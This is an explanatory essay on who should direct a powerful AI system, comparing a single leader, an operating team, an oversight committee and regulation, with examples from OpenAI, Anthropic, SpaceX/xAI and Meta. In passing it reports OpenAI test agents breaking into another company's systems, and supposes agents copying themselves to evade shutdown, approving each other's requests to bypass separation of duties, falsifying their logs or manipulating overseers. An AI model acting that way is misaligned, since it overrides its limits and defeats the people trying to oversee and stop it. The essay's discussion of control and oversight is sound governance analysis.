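# Who should direct a powerful AI system: a single leader, an operating team, an oversight committee or regulators

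## What it means to direct a powerful AI system

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that write software, run experiments and work for hours at a time as agents, acting through other programs as well as answering questions. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Directing such a system means deciding what it learns, what it may do, who may use it and when it must stop. Today the companies make most of these decisions themselves. People disagree about whether they should, and the proposals fall into four broad designs: one leader, an assigned team of staff, a committee that oversees the staff and reports to the public, or government regulation.

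The choice matters because the danger from AI can vary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that it depends heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he stands to benefit if people believe that careful builders make a difference, but his example is hard to dispute. Whether a company loses control of a model depends partly on whether it is willing, or obliged, to hold the model back when something looks wrong.

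In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI progress could go very badly if people lost control of AI or if AI concentrated enormous power in one person, company or country. Scribner's (2026) *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* reported his view that avoiding both means finding a "narrow middle path". The path is narrow because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, describes the conflict. Fear of misuse or runaway systems is a reason to restrict the best models to governments and trusted parties, while fear of concentrated power is a reason to spread them widely and make their use by governments and laboratories more transparent.

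Altman returned to the subject on 30 November. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he called for limits on how much smarter than people "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, can become. He said the limits should rise as confidence in safety grows. Somebody would have to set the limits and judge when to raise them.

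### The decisions

A company first chooses how large a model to train, on what material, and for what kind of work. It also chooses the rules the model should follow, such as which requests to refuse and whose instructions take priority. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that people around the world should instead decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" for AI systems, with individual users free to adjust a model's behaviour inside those bounds. They did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

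Directing an AI system also involves controlling access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

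Outsiders most easily overlook the stage when a company's own staff use a model, since nothing has gone on sale. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives two reasons to take this stage seriously. First, researchers often work with versions of a model that lack the public version's safeguards, and a malicious insider could exploit that. Second, models used inside a company increasingly shape later models. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the company's internal code. A flawed model doing such work could corrupt experiments or hide inconvenient results long before any customer saw it.

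A company can make the last decision, to stop, at any point. It can halt a training run, cancel a release or shut down a system already in use.

Release gets most of the public attention, but an overseer who has a say only over release has little influence, because most decisions have already been made by then. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, many of which made it all but inevitable, such as which tests to run, which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor. According to the Free Press Journal, Altman said that the laboratories' earlier safety frameworks concentrated on deploying finished models and paid less attention to what happens during development. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe enough, before training runs that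 it expects to raise a model's abilities substantially.

A decision right is the recognised power to make a given decision about an AI system. Different people can hold different decision rights, or different shares of the same one. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that under OpenAI's first safety framework, a technical team would measure a model's risks, an advisory group would review the team's reports, the company's leadership would decide, and the board of directors could veto the decision. The framework also set thresholds in advance, allowing OpenAI to release only models that scored "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rules only move discretion to whoever defines the threshold, measures the model and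 certifies the result.

### Technical control and institutional control

In November 2026 OpenAI described a system called Control Room, which can cut off further model output from a research job within 35 seconds of someone ordering a halt. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI built the control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so a halt does not depend on each research project having its own off switch.

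Technical control means that people can monitor, constrain or stop the system. It does not determine who gives the order. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the other half of the problem institutional control, meaning whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that the system should be stopped. Lacking any one of these can be enough to make the other three ineffective. An engineer may be able to stop the system but never hear about the warning. An outside evaluator may see all the evidence but have the power only to publish it. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch has a reason to interpret the evidence favorably, and a careful reviewer may finish after the company has already trained the next model. Institutional control depends on technical control, because an order to stop the system has no effect if nobody can carry it out. Technical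 control can exist without institutional control, but people may then fail to use even a perfect off switch.

Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system, not just advise a halt. OpenAI gave some of its staff a form of this power in August 2026, after its test agents had broken into another company's systems in July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to continue. Even with instructions given in advance, the people need up to half an hour, while the machinery needs seconds.

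Some actions cannot be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over such actions exists only if somebody can prevent them.

### Four designs

Under a single leader, one person can make the main decisions and nobody can easily overrule or remove that person. A chief executive whom the board could quickly dismiss may therefore turn out not to be a single leader in a crisis, even if they look like one on an ordinary day.

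An operating team is a named group of staff who run the system within limits that someone else has set. Its members work with the system daily and know it best.

An oversight committee is separate from the operators and reviews their decisions. It may be able to block those decisions or only comment on them. The kind considered here also reports to the public.

Regulation means binding rules for those who build or run AI systems, made and enforced by a public authority. Companies' promises to follow good practice, including those made at the White House, are not regulation.

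Real organisations mix these designs. At OpenAI in late 2026, staff assess at each stage whether a model's protections are sufficient, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review their conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which combines parts of several designs without adding a regulator. Almost every large developer has a leader, operators and some sort of reviewer, so the useful question is whose view prevails when they disagree.

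### Acting on someone else's behalf

All four designs face what economists call a principal-agent problem. This arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more about the job and wants somewhat different things. (An agent in this sense is a person or an organisation, not an AI agent.) For example, someone selling a house relies on an estate agent who knows the market better and may prefer a quick sale to a higher price.

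In AI these relationships form a chain. The public relies on governments to protect it, governments rely on company boards to supervise the companies, boards rely on executives, and executives rely on the operators who train and run the models. At each link, the lower party may know more than the one above it and may have stronger reasons to continue than to pause. A worrying test result has to pass up the chain through several people who would prefer it to be wrong before it reaches anyone accountable to voters.

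Adding an overseer helps, but the overseer must also be checked. As Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, a supervisor may depend on the laboratory for information, access and expertise, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the supervisor is doing a good job. Over time the overseer may come to serve those it is meant to oversee, a process known as capture. The paper offers no way out of this regress: "There is no last checker, only the next one." Having a single leader shortens the chain of checks, but that doesn't solve the problem for the public, because it removes the people who could have said no to the leader.

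### Three standards of comparison

Trust, as a standard, covers both whether the people affected by a decision have good reason to rely on whoever made it and whether they do. These can differ, since people may trust a popular founder more than the evidence supports, or a competent regulator less.

Accountability combines answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision, with real consequences when the explanation is inadequate. Suppose a committee makes a company publish its reasons for releasing a model that then causes harm. The company is answerable, and it is also accountable if the committee can have the model withdrawn or the person responsible removed. But people who expect punishment for every bad outcome will avoid hard cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would have reviewers judge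 how someone reached a decision, given what was known at the time, rather than how it turned out.

Vulnerability to abuse is how easily someone could use the system, or the power to direct it, for private ends. Abuse can be as minor as a manager hiding a bad test result or as serious as a faction using AI to seize a government. A design can do well on one standard and badly on another, as when the public trusts a leader whom nobody can remove.

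### One decision to try them on

Suppose a company has just finished training a new model. Outside evaluators are reviewing it and need two more months. The company wants the model to start running its AI research now, which would mean choosing experiments, writing the code and shaping the next model. A competitor may overtake the company if it waits, but if it goes ahead, the model will influence its successor before anyone outside the company has established whether the model is safe to rely on.

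The company is invented, but its problem resembles a real one. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI could, if left unchecked, outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Two months later, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. It also indicates how much progress waiting could delay, reporting that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

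Outside reviews can take longer than either period. When OpenAI admitted four evaluators in November, one of them, Apollo Research, planned to keep a team of six inside the company for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A company could therefore observe the longest wait that Amodei suggests and still put its model to work before a review of that length had ended. OpenAI's own position, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports it, is that whether to proceed with AI that improves itself without people must depend on human control and on "informed democratic choices". That principle does not tell the invented company whose permission it needs on Monday morning. The four designs do:

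- Under a single leader, the chief executive decides, after consulting whomever he or she likes.
- Under an operating team, the staff who run the model decide, provided that the limits set for them allow this use before the review is complete.
- Under an oversight committee, the company proposes and the committee approves or refuses, or, if it has no power to block, publishes its objection while the company goes ahead.
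- Under regulation, a public authority decides, either through a general rule that such work must wait for the review or through a ruling on this particular model.

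## The case for a single leader

A chief executive with full control of the hypothetical company could deploy the new model immediately, or withhold it until the evaluators finish, without calling a meeting. Defenders of a single leader see this speed as a safety advantage as well as a commercial one, because a committee that meets days later would be of little use if a model were breaking out of its sandbox.

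Elon Musk's companies offer some evidence of how quickly a company can move under one leader. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, has owned xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, since February 2026. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public, reports that xAI brought the first part of its Colossus data centre online in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91. The company gives the industry benchmark for a 100-megawatt site as about two years, and credits the difference to doing most of the work in-house and to a culture that Musk instilled.

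SpaceX wrote this while trying to sell shares. The comparison also favors the company, because the first cluster went into the shell of an existing factory, while the benchmark is for construction on undeveloped land. Building quickly is also a different skill from judging whether a model is safe to use.

Relying on one person can also cause delays. SpaceX warns investors that Musk does not work for it full time, since he also runs Tesla and has roles at other companies, including Neuralink and The Boring Company. A fast halt does not have to depend on one person either. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected breaches, staff can pause the activity without first reaching the chief executive.

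### Resisting investors

Investors may want to sell a model before it is ready. A founder whom they cannot outvote can refuse, and can pay for safety research that earns nothing for years. Companies with powerful founders make a more general version of this argument. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) to shareholders, the board says that giving some shares extra votes lets directors and managers concentrate on the long term. The board adds that various studies, which it does not name, have found no harm to company performance from such arrangements.

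Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 after its spending on AI alarmed investors. The pension fund of NorthStar Asset Management, a Meta shareholder, treats the loss as a failure of governance and cites it as a reason to end the extra votes. A defender of founder control could answer that a founder should be able to withstand exactly this sort of pressure.

Protection from investors lets a leader delay a profitable model on safety grounds, but it also lets a leader continue with a dangerous one over shareholders' objections. The argument supports safer AI only if the leader is more cautious than the investors, and the voting rules don't ensure that.

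### One person to hold responsible

A ship's captain can delegate work but remains responsible for everything that happens aboard, including the crew's mistakes. Armies follow a related principle, unity of command, under which each soldier takes orders from one superior. In American federal agencies, a named senior official must formally accept the risk of a computer system before the agency uses it.

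When many people make the decisions that lead to an AI system's release, each can assume that somebody else checked the part that mattered. A single leader who knows they will be blamed for a failure has a reason to ask awkward questions before approving the release. The public also knows who is responsible, which is rarely true when a committee decides.

But military and security practice only partly supports the case for a single leader. A navy can relieve a captain of command, and the official who accepts a security risk has superiors too. In both cases one person decides, but someone above can remove that person. A single leader has nobody above them, and so may be responsible for decisions without being held accountable for them. Courts can still impose consequences, but usually after the damage is done.

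### How founders keep control of listed companies

Selling shares to the public normally dilutes a founder's power, because each share carries a vote. Many technology companies avoid this by issuing two classes of share. At Meta, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, held about 342 million Class B shares on 1 April 2026. According to Meta, these gave him 60.8% of the votes, although he owned only about 13% of the company's shares.

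NorthStar asked Meta to move to one vote per share, over seven years if necessary. The proposal won 26.5% of the vote in May 2026, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, at least two thirds of the other votes must have been in favour.

SpaceX also gives its Class B shares ten votes each. It listed in June 2026 and raised about $75 billion, as Michigan Public reported in *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). The prospectus put Musk's share of the votes after the listing at 82.4%, or 84.4% counting shares he could acquire through options. Webull described a later ownership filing that showed he still controlled more than 82%. Part of that voting power comes from 1.3 billion shares that he can vote now but will own outright only if SpaceX meets performance and other conditions.

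Class B shareholders at SpaceX elect 51% of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Musk holds more than 93% of the Class B shares. Fund overseers concluded in a letter reported by Fortune (2026) that he can lose his job only by voting against himself. Governance experts cited in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* say that company boards usually keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive, even where a founder has most of the votes.

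*Forget 'TechnoKing'* (2026) recounts an argument by Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, that Musk was destroying the three strongest powers shareholders have over a chief executive, beginning with the vote. Suing is also difficult, because the company's bylaws require shareholders who sue on its behalf to hold at least 3% of its shares between them, a stake that cost about $53 billion at the expected offer price.

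### The fight for control of OpenAI

Musk had sought control of an AI company before, at OpenAI. He, Altman and others founded it in 2015 as a non-profit that would safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in any subject. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit company to raise money and attract staff. Musk, who had donated $38 million, wanted to control the for-profit company, but the other founders refused, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He left the board in 2018.

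The details emerged in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and others came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk accused them of betraying the non-profit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that he presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original commitment to safety.

Altman told the jury that Musk had at first proposed to take 90% of the new company's equity. The number later came down, but CTV News quotes Altman as saying "it always was a majority". According to Altman, Musk said he wanted control only in the early days, but he would not sign a contract to that effect. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders had started OpenAI partly to keep AGI out of any single person's hands, "no matter how good their intents are". Courthouse News quotes an email in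 which he had made the same point to his co-founders before the trial.

The co-founders also asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, a moment Altman called "hair-raising." In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls Musk saying "something like" he had not thought about it much, but maybe he should pass it to his children. The AP text that Click2Houston (2026) published words the answer almost identically. Altman was giving the gist of a conversation from years earlier.

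Sam Altman's account of Musk's motives describes the outlook behind single-leader control rather well. Quartz (2026) reported him as saying that Musk did not generally trust other people with important decisions and had made it a rule to join only ventures that he controlled. Altman was a defendant with a lot to lose, however, and had competed with Musk to become OpenAI's chief executive. Musk's lawyers attacked his honesty, citing former colleagues, some of whom had been involved in the board's brief dismissal of him in 2023.

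On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

### Succession and removal

The co-founders' question is hard for any company built around one person. The arguments that a single leader can act quickly and plan for the long term depend on that person's ability and character. When the leader dies, their votes can pass to someone who may lack that ability.

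At SpaceX, a Class B share normally becomes an ordinary one-vote share when its owner transfers it. SpaceX makes exceptions for transfers within a family and for some estate planning, and says it may issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain permitted entities. His children could therefore inherit control of the company that owns xAI, much as Altman says Musk once suggested for OpenAI. SpaceX would also need to find a new chief executive, and it warns that the search could be "lengthy and uncertain".

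Under Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, the lead independent director becomes interim chair if the chair dies or is incapacitated. Zuckerberg's shares, and the votes they carry, would go to people or entities he has chosen, according to a copy of Meta's risk disclosures on TipRanks. Investors have some reason to think about this, since Meta has warned them about his combat sports and other dangerous hobbies. He responded to coverage of the warning with "High risk = high reward", Fortune (2024) reported.

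A leader who lives a long time may also become reckless or turn out to be wrong. Shareholders who lose confidence can sell, and many SpaceX shareholders evidently did. The share price fell from a peak of more than $225 in mid-June to about $125 in early August, erasing over $1 trillion of market value, yet Musk kept his majority. Most people whom a powerful AI system would affect own no shares, so they cannot object even by selling.

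### Changes to Grok

Whoever controls an AI company could also control what its models tell people. According to SpaceX, Grok's AI features had about 117 million monthly users in early 2026. Grok favoured particular views in at least four episodes in 2025, most of them caused by its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's question.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. According to Fortune (2025), he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the change after users pointed it out.

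In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m., said the change broke company policy, and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. It did not say who was responsible. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out that Musk often shared similar claims, which is suggestive but does not show that he was involved.

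xAI itself revised Grok's prompt in early July, after Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Users then reported that its answers had moved to the right. In one answer, Grok cited the conservative Heritage Foundation while warning against electing more Democrats. Fortune (2025) reported that Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new instructions. Musk's complaint makes it likely that the revision was meant to please him, but it doesn't prove that he ordered it.

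Later that month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. If so, nobody ordered the behaviour. The company rewrote the prompt to stop it, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

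These episodes suggest that a dominant leader may not need to tell anyone to bias an AI system, though they don't prove that Musk personally did so with Grok. By Babuschkin's account, the employee in February thought the change would help, and Grok 4 gave weight to Musk's opinions without being told to. The episodes also weaken the argument about responsibility, because everyone could name xAI's leader, but in May the public did not learn who had changed the prompt.

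### Limits that a leader accepts

Defenders of a single leader can reply that a sensible one will accept limits. Musk argued for such limits in early 2024, when he wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla before making it a leader in AI and robotics. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) quotes him as writing that this would be enough to be influential, "but not so much that I can't be overturned". Two years later, however, he took more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

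A limit like this lasts only as long as the leader wants it to, unless someone else can enforce it. xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts is useful, since outsiders caught the February change by reading them, but xAI can withdraw the promise. Limits written into a company's charter are stronger, though how strong depends on who can rewrite the charter. At SpaceX, any change to the rights of Class B shares needs the consent of the Class B shareholders, which in practice means Musk's consent.

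Limits on a leader's control are easier to set before the leader can block them. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, recommends that companies phase out unequal voting rights over seven years. A founder who needs money might agree to such a deadline before the company lists, and it would then take effect even if the founder later objected. It is too late to impose one at Meta, because Zuckerberg can vote it down every year. OpenAI's other founders wanted Musk to promise in writing that he would give up control, and when he would not sign, they could still refuse him.

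A leader whom a contract, a court or a board can actually stop is no longer a single leader in the strict sense, but much of the case for having one still applies. One named person can still make daily decisions quickly and take the blame for them, as a captain does, provided that somebody else sets the limits and can remove that person from command.

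## The case for an assigned operating team

An operating team works under a written mandate from a chief executive, a board or a government. The mandate lists the team's members and sets out what they may do with the AI system, how much they may spend and which decisions they must refer upward. At the invented company, the mandate might let the team run the new model on approved projects and spend up to a fixed sum on computing each week, but require permission from above to connect the model to the internet, however little that cost.

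Engineers can build a similar mandate into the software that controls AI agents. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a control point outside the model that checks each action an agent proposes, then allows it, refuses it or holds it for approval. If the action needs approval, the software halts the run before the agent acts and saves its place until a person answers. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) also limits how often an agent can call other programs, because an agent stuck in a loop can run up large costs without breaking any other rule. For agents that handle money, *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) recommends stopping whenever the software cannot verify the mandate or an approval. A named person stays responsible for the mandate and its consequences.

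People who work with a model every day are likely to see trouble first. They may notice a strange log entry, or a test that the model passes too easily, long before a director reads a report. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expects technical staff to be the first to learn of dangers that emerge in a model. However, staff may notice a warning sign without understanding it. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic about two months before an audit established what it meant.

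A team can also divide a task so that nobody can complete it alone. Someone who wanted to release a dangerous model would then need colleagues to help or fail to notice.

### Dividing the work

Separation of duties comes from accounting, where the person who enters a payment cannot approve it and the person who approves it cannot hold the money. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that the rule assumes people miss their own mistakes, not that they are dishonest.

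On an AI team, an engineer who rewrites a model's standing instructions would need someone else to approve the change. Such a rule might have helped xAI in February 2025, when, according to its co-founder, an employee changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone. The rule works best when software enforces it. *ContextNest* (2026) proposes that nobody, not even a senior reviewer, be able to publish a version they wrote of a document that AI agents rely on. The check runs in the system that changes a document's status rather than in the user interface, so a faulty or altered program cannot skip it.

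AI agents can get around the rule in a way that people usually can't. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes a warning that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". If one agent drafts a change and a copy of the same model approves it, the approval may not be an independent check. *OpenPort Protocol* therefore requires that an agent's working credentials never be enough to approve a high-risk change.

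Two-person approval is stricter, because two people must authorise the same act. The US Air Force has used it for nuclear weapons, with two officers turning keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) applies a rule from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to AI model weights. It requires two authorised people to approve an operation on the weights, and at least one must be a designated custodian. A company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds all of it.

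NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff so that collusion is harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public safety needs an immediate response. A sensible team might therefore require two people to release a model but only one to stop it.

### Letting one person say no

Before a rocket launch, the controllers at each station answer "go" or "no-go" in turn. A single "no-go" delays the launch, and the person who objects does not have to persuade the others first. An AI team could take the same poll before a training run, asking the people responsible for security, testing and computing equipment.

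A launch poll happens at a set time and includes only the people on the list. In Toyota's factories, anyone on the production line may pull the andon cord at any moment if they suspect a fault, and the line stops while staff deal with the problem. Offshore oil installations in the United States have a similar rule called stop-work authority.

People who have such a power may not use it. In 1977 two airliners collided at Tenerife, in the deadliest accident in aviation history, after a junior officer doubted the captain's decision but did not insist. Airlines have since trained junior crew to be more assertive. Rosenbacke and colleagues would treat a stop authority as unproven until someone has used or tested it. They would not score a team by its number of stops, because frequent stops can mean either alert staff or poor work earlier on. They put more weight on how many decisions changed after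 someone challenged them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues present these examples only as illustrations. They show that the devices are practical, but not that they would work for AI. Stopping a car assembly line leaves the half-built cars in place, but an AI agent may keep running after a shutdown if it has already copied itself to another company's computers.

### Owners and expiry dates

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, so that responsibility isn't lost in a group. They also want the team to start a record before anyone acts, listing who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public would see a summary. Objectors' names would stay private, but the name of anyone who overrode a warning would not. If staff add objections after the action, the record is misleading,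 because those objections came too late to change the outcome. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

An AI agent complicates ownership because it can keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has left. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, and only a fifth had a set process for retiring old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat its figures as rough.

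The remedy is a register of agents. Each agent in it has a named owner, who writes its purpose in one line, and only the permissions that purpose needs. Each also has an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system logs what the agent does, since an agent might falsify its own log.

### A government project with a safety board

Hastings-Woodhouse combines several of these devices in a plan for a hypothetical project in which the US government takes direct control of building AGI. She takes no position on whether it should. In her plan, technical teams build and run the models, and a civilian-led board of technical experts, with binding powers from Congress, sets their limits.

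The board would decide whether the project may train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether staff may use a finished model for particular kinds of research. The technical teams would bring it a safety case at a series of checkpoints:

- before pre-training, the first and longest stage of training;
- before post-training, which refines the model's behaviour;
- before anyone uses the model inside the project;
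- before the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power.

Going ahead would take a supermajority, but a simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new test. The project would not take a step unless the teams could show it was safe, even if they failed only because the science was not ready. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such a failure is quite likely for very advanced models, and concludes that the project should expect to pause.

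Operators would not have to wait for the board in an emergency. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run through a single contact, a role senior staff would take in turns. The contact would stay away from the model while on duty so that it could not manipulate them. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board within several more hours, and the board would have the final say on restarting.

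A spy, or an employee with a grudge, could sabotage the project by abusing the power to order an immediate halt. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a milder version, in which staff could only request a pause and a review team would answer quickly. She prefers the immediate halt because nobody can yet rule out a model becoming dangerous within hours. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage from a false alarm.

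The board would be responsible only for technical safety. It could stop a model but not decide how the government should use AI against rivals or negotiate with them after a pause. This restriction is meant to keep a small group of experts from gaining too much power. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the boundary is blurred, since fear of a rival could affect how much risk the members accept.

She leaves the wider danger of concentrated power out of her report, although she tells the project to plan for an "internal coup" by some of its own people. This is a serious gap because a model that obeys its operators perfectly might pass every technical test and still help a president or a faction seize control, and the board would have no grounds to refuse the model.

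### The nuclear models for the board

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on three American bodies. The Interim Committee of 1945 advised the president on atomic energy, with help from four physicists who were not full members. She wants the experts to be full members with binding votes. She takes the method of appointment from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Department of Energy must answer this board's recommendations but may reject them. Her model for binding power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes rules for civilian reactors.

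The weapons-site board has struggled to keep operating. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2025 that the board had not had all five members since 2017 and had lost its quorum in January 2025. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* warned that after a year without a quorum, the board would essentially be able to offer only non-binding advice. By late October it had one member, according to Shetty (2025) in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. The law entitles the board to prompt and unfettered access, but its chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that it could not get unredacted reports or schedules of highly hazardous work, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

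The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has more power but is losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* quotes an NRC commissioner as saying that 510 employees, many of them senior, had left in 16 months, while 59 had joined.

A Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 creates a further problem for the proposal, which came out nine months earlier. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the court overturned a 91-year-old precedent that had kept presidents from dismissing members of independent agencies at will. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, the ruling covers multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. A board that could forbid a training run would probably be one of them, so a president who wanted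 the run to continue could dismiss the members who had voted against it.

### What the mandate may not show

Operators depend on their employer for pay, promotion and often shares. An operator who pulls the cord to stop work could delay the company by months and become unpopular. Team members may also hold the same assumptions, particularly if the company hired them for their enthusiasm. Polling the team before a launch is little help when everyone has misread the evidence in the same way. Hastings-Woodhouse expects organisations to favour people whose safety assessments are less cautious, unless strong safeguards prevent it.

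The company may also replace team members with the AI systems they run. When ten people divide a task, any of them can refuse an order, which is a check on leaders. If one person does the same task with nine AI agents, perhaps nobody will refuse, and that check is lost even though the organisation chart might still show ten separate roles.

Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that power then moves to whoever configures the agents. He borrows the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the formal right to give a command and the probability of being obeyed. In his view, an agent with no ambitions of its own is a perfect instrument for the people who choose its goal, its available actions and the records it consults to see what it may do. Suppose a mandate requires approval for any experiment above a certain cost. An engineer who can edit the agents' settings could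 raise that limit without changing the written mandate. Agents don't always behave as their designers intend, as OpenAI found in July 2026, but the engineer would still have more power than the mandate shows.

Defenders of the design can answer some of these objections by proposing protections for dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse would copy a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a panel of three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. The panel would have to try to resolve the dispute, not just record it, and the objector could appeal. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, though colleagues on a small team might guess who it was. Agencies have occasionally retaliated against dissenters despite their own rules, and nobody has tested whether American whistleblower law covers these channels.

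Pay is harder to fix. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the person who challenges a decision to have pay and promotion that do not depend on the decision going ahead. They propose paying supervisors stationed inside the laboratories from a fund that all the companies contribute to. This would suit operators less well because they are employees, but a company could at least stop tying their bonuses to launch dates.

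Shariff would deal with configuration by having companies record who sets each agent's goal, who sets its limits and who controls the records it checks. Three people would sign off the findings: a business manager to confirm that the written policy is current, an engineer to confirm that the logs are complete, and a compliance or risk officer to confirm that the intended use gives no one unreviewed power. He also recommends an independent audit, or oversight by a board's risk committee, and acknowledges that this would restrict the kind of executive job he has an interest in holding. He has not yet tested the method.

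### The team and the unfinished review

At the invented company, the team would check its mandate first. If the mandate requires referral before an unreviewed model does AI research, the team cannot start that research without it, whatever the competitor is doing. If the mandate doesn't cover this case, an eager team might take that as permission, so a careful author would make referral the default.

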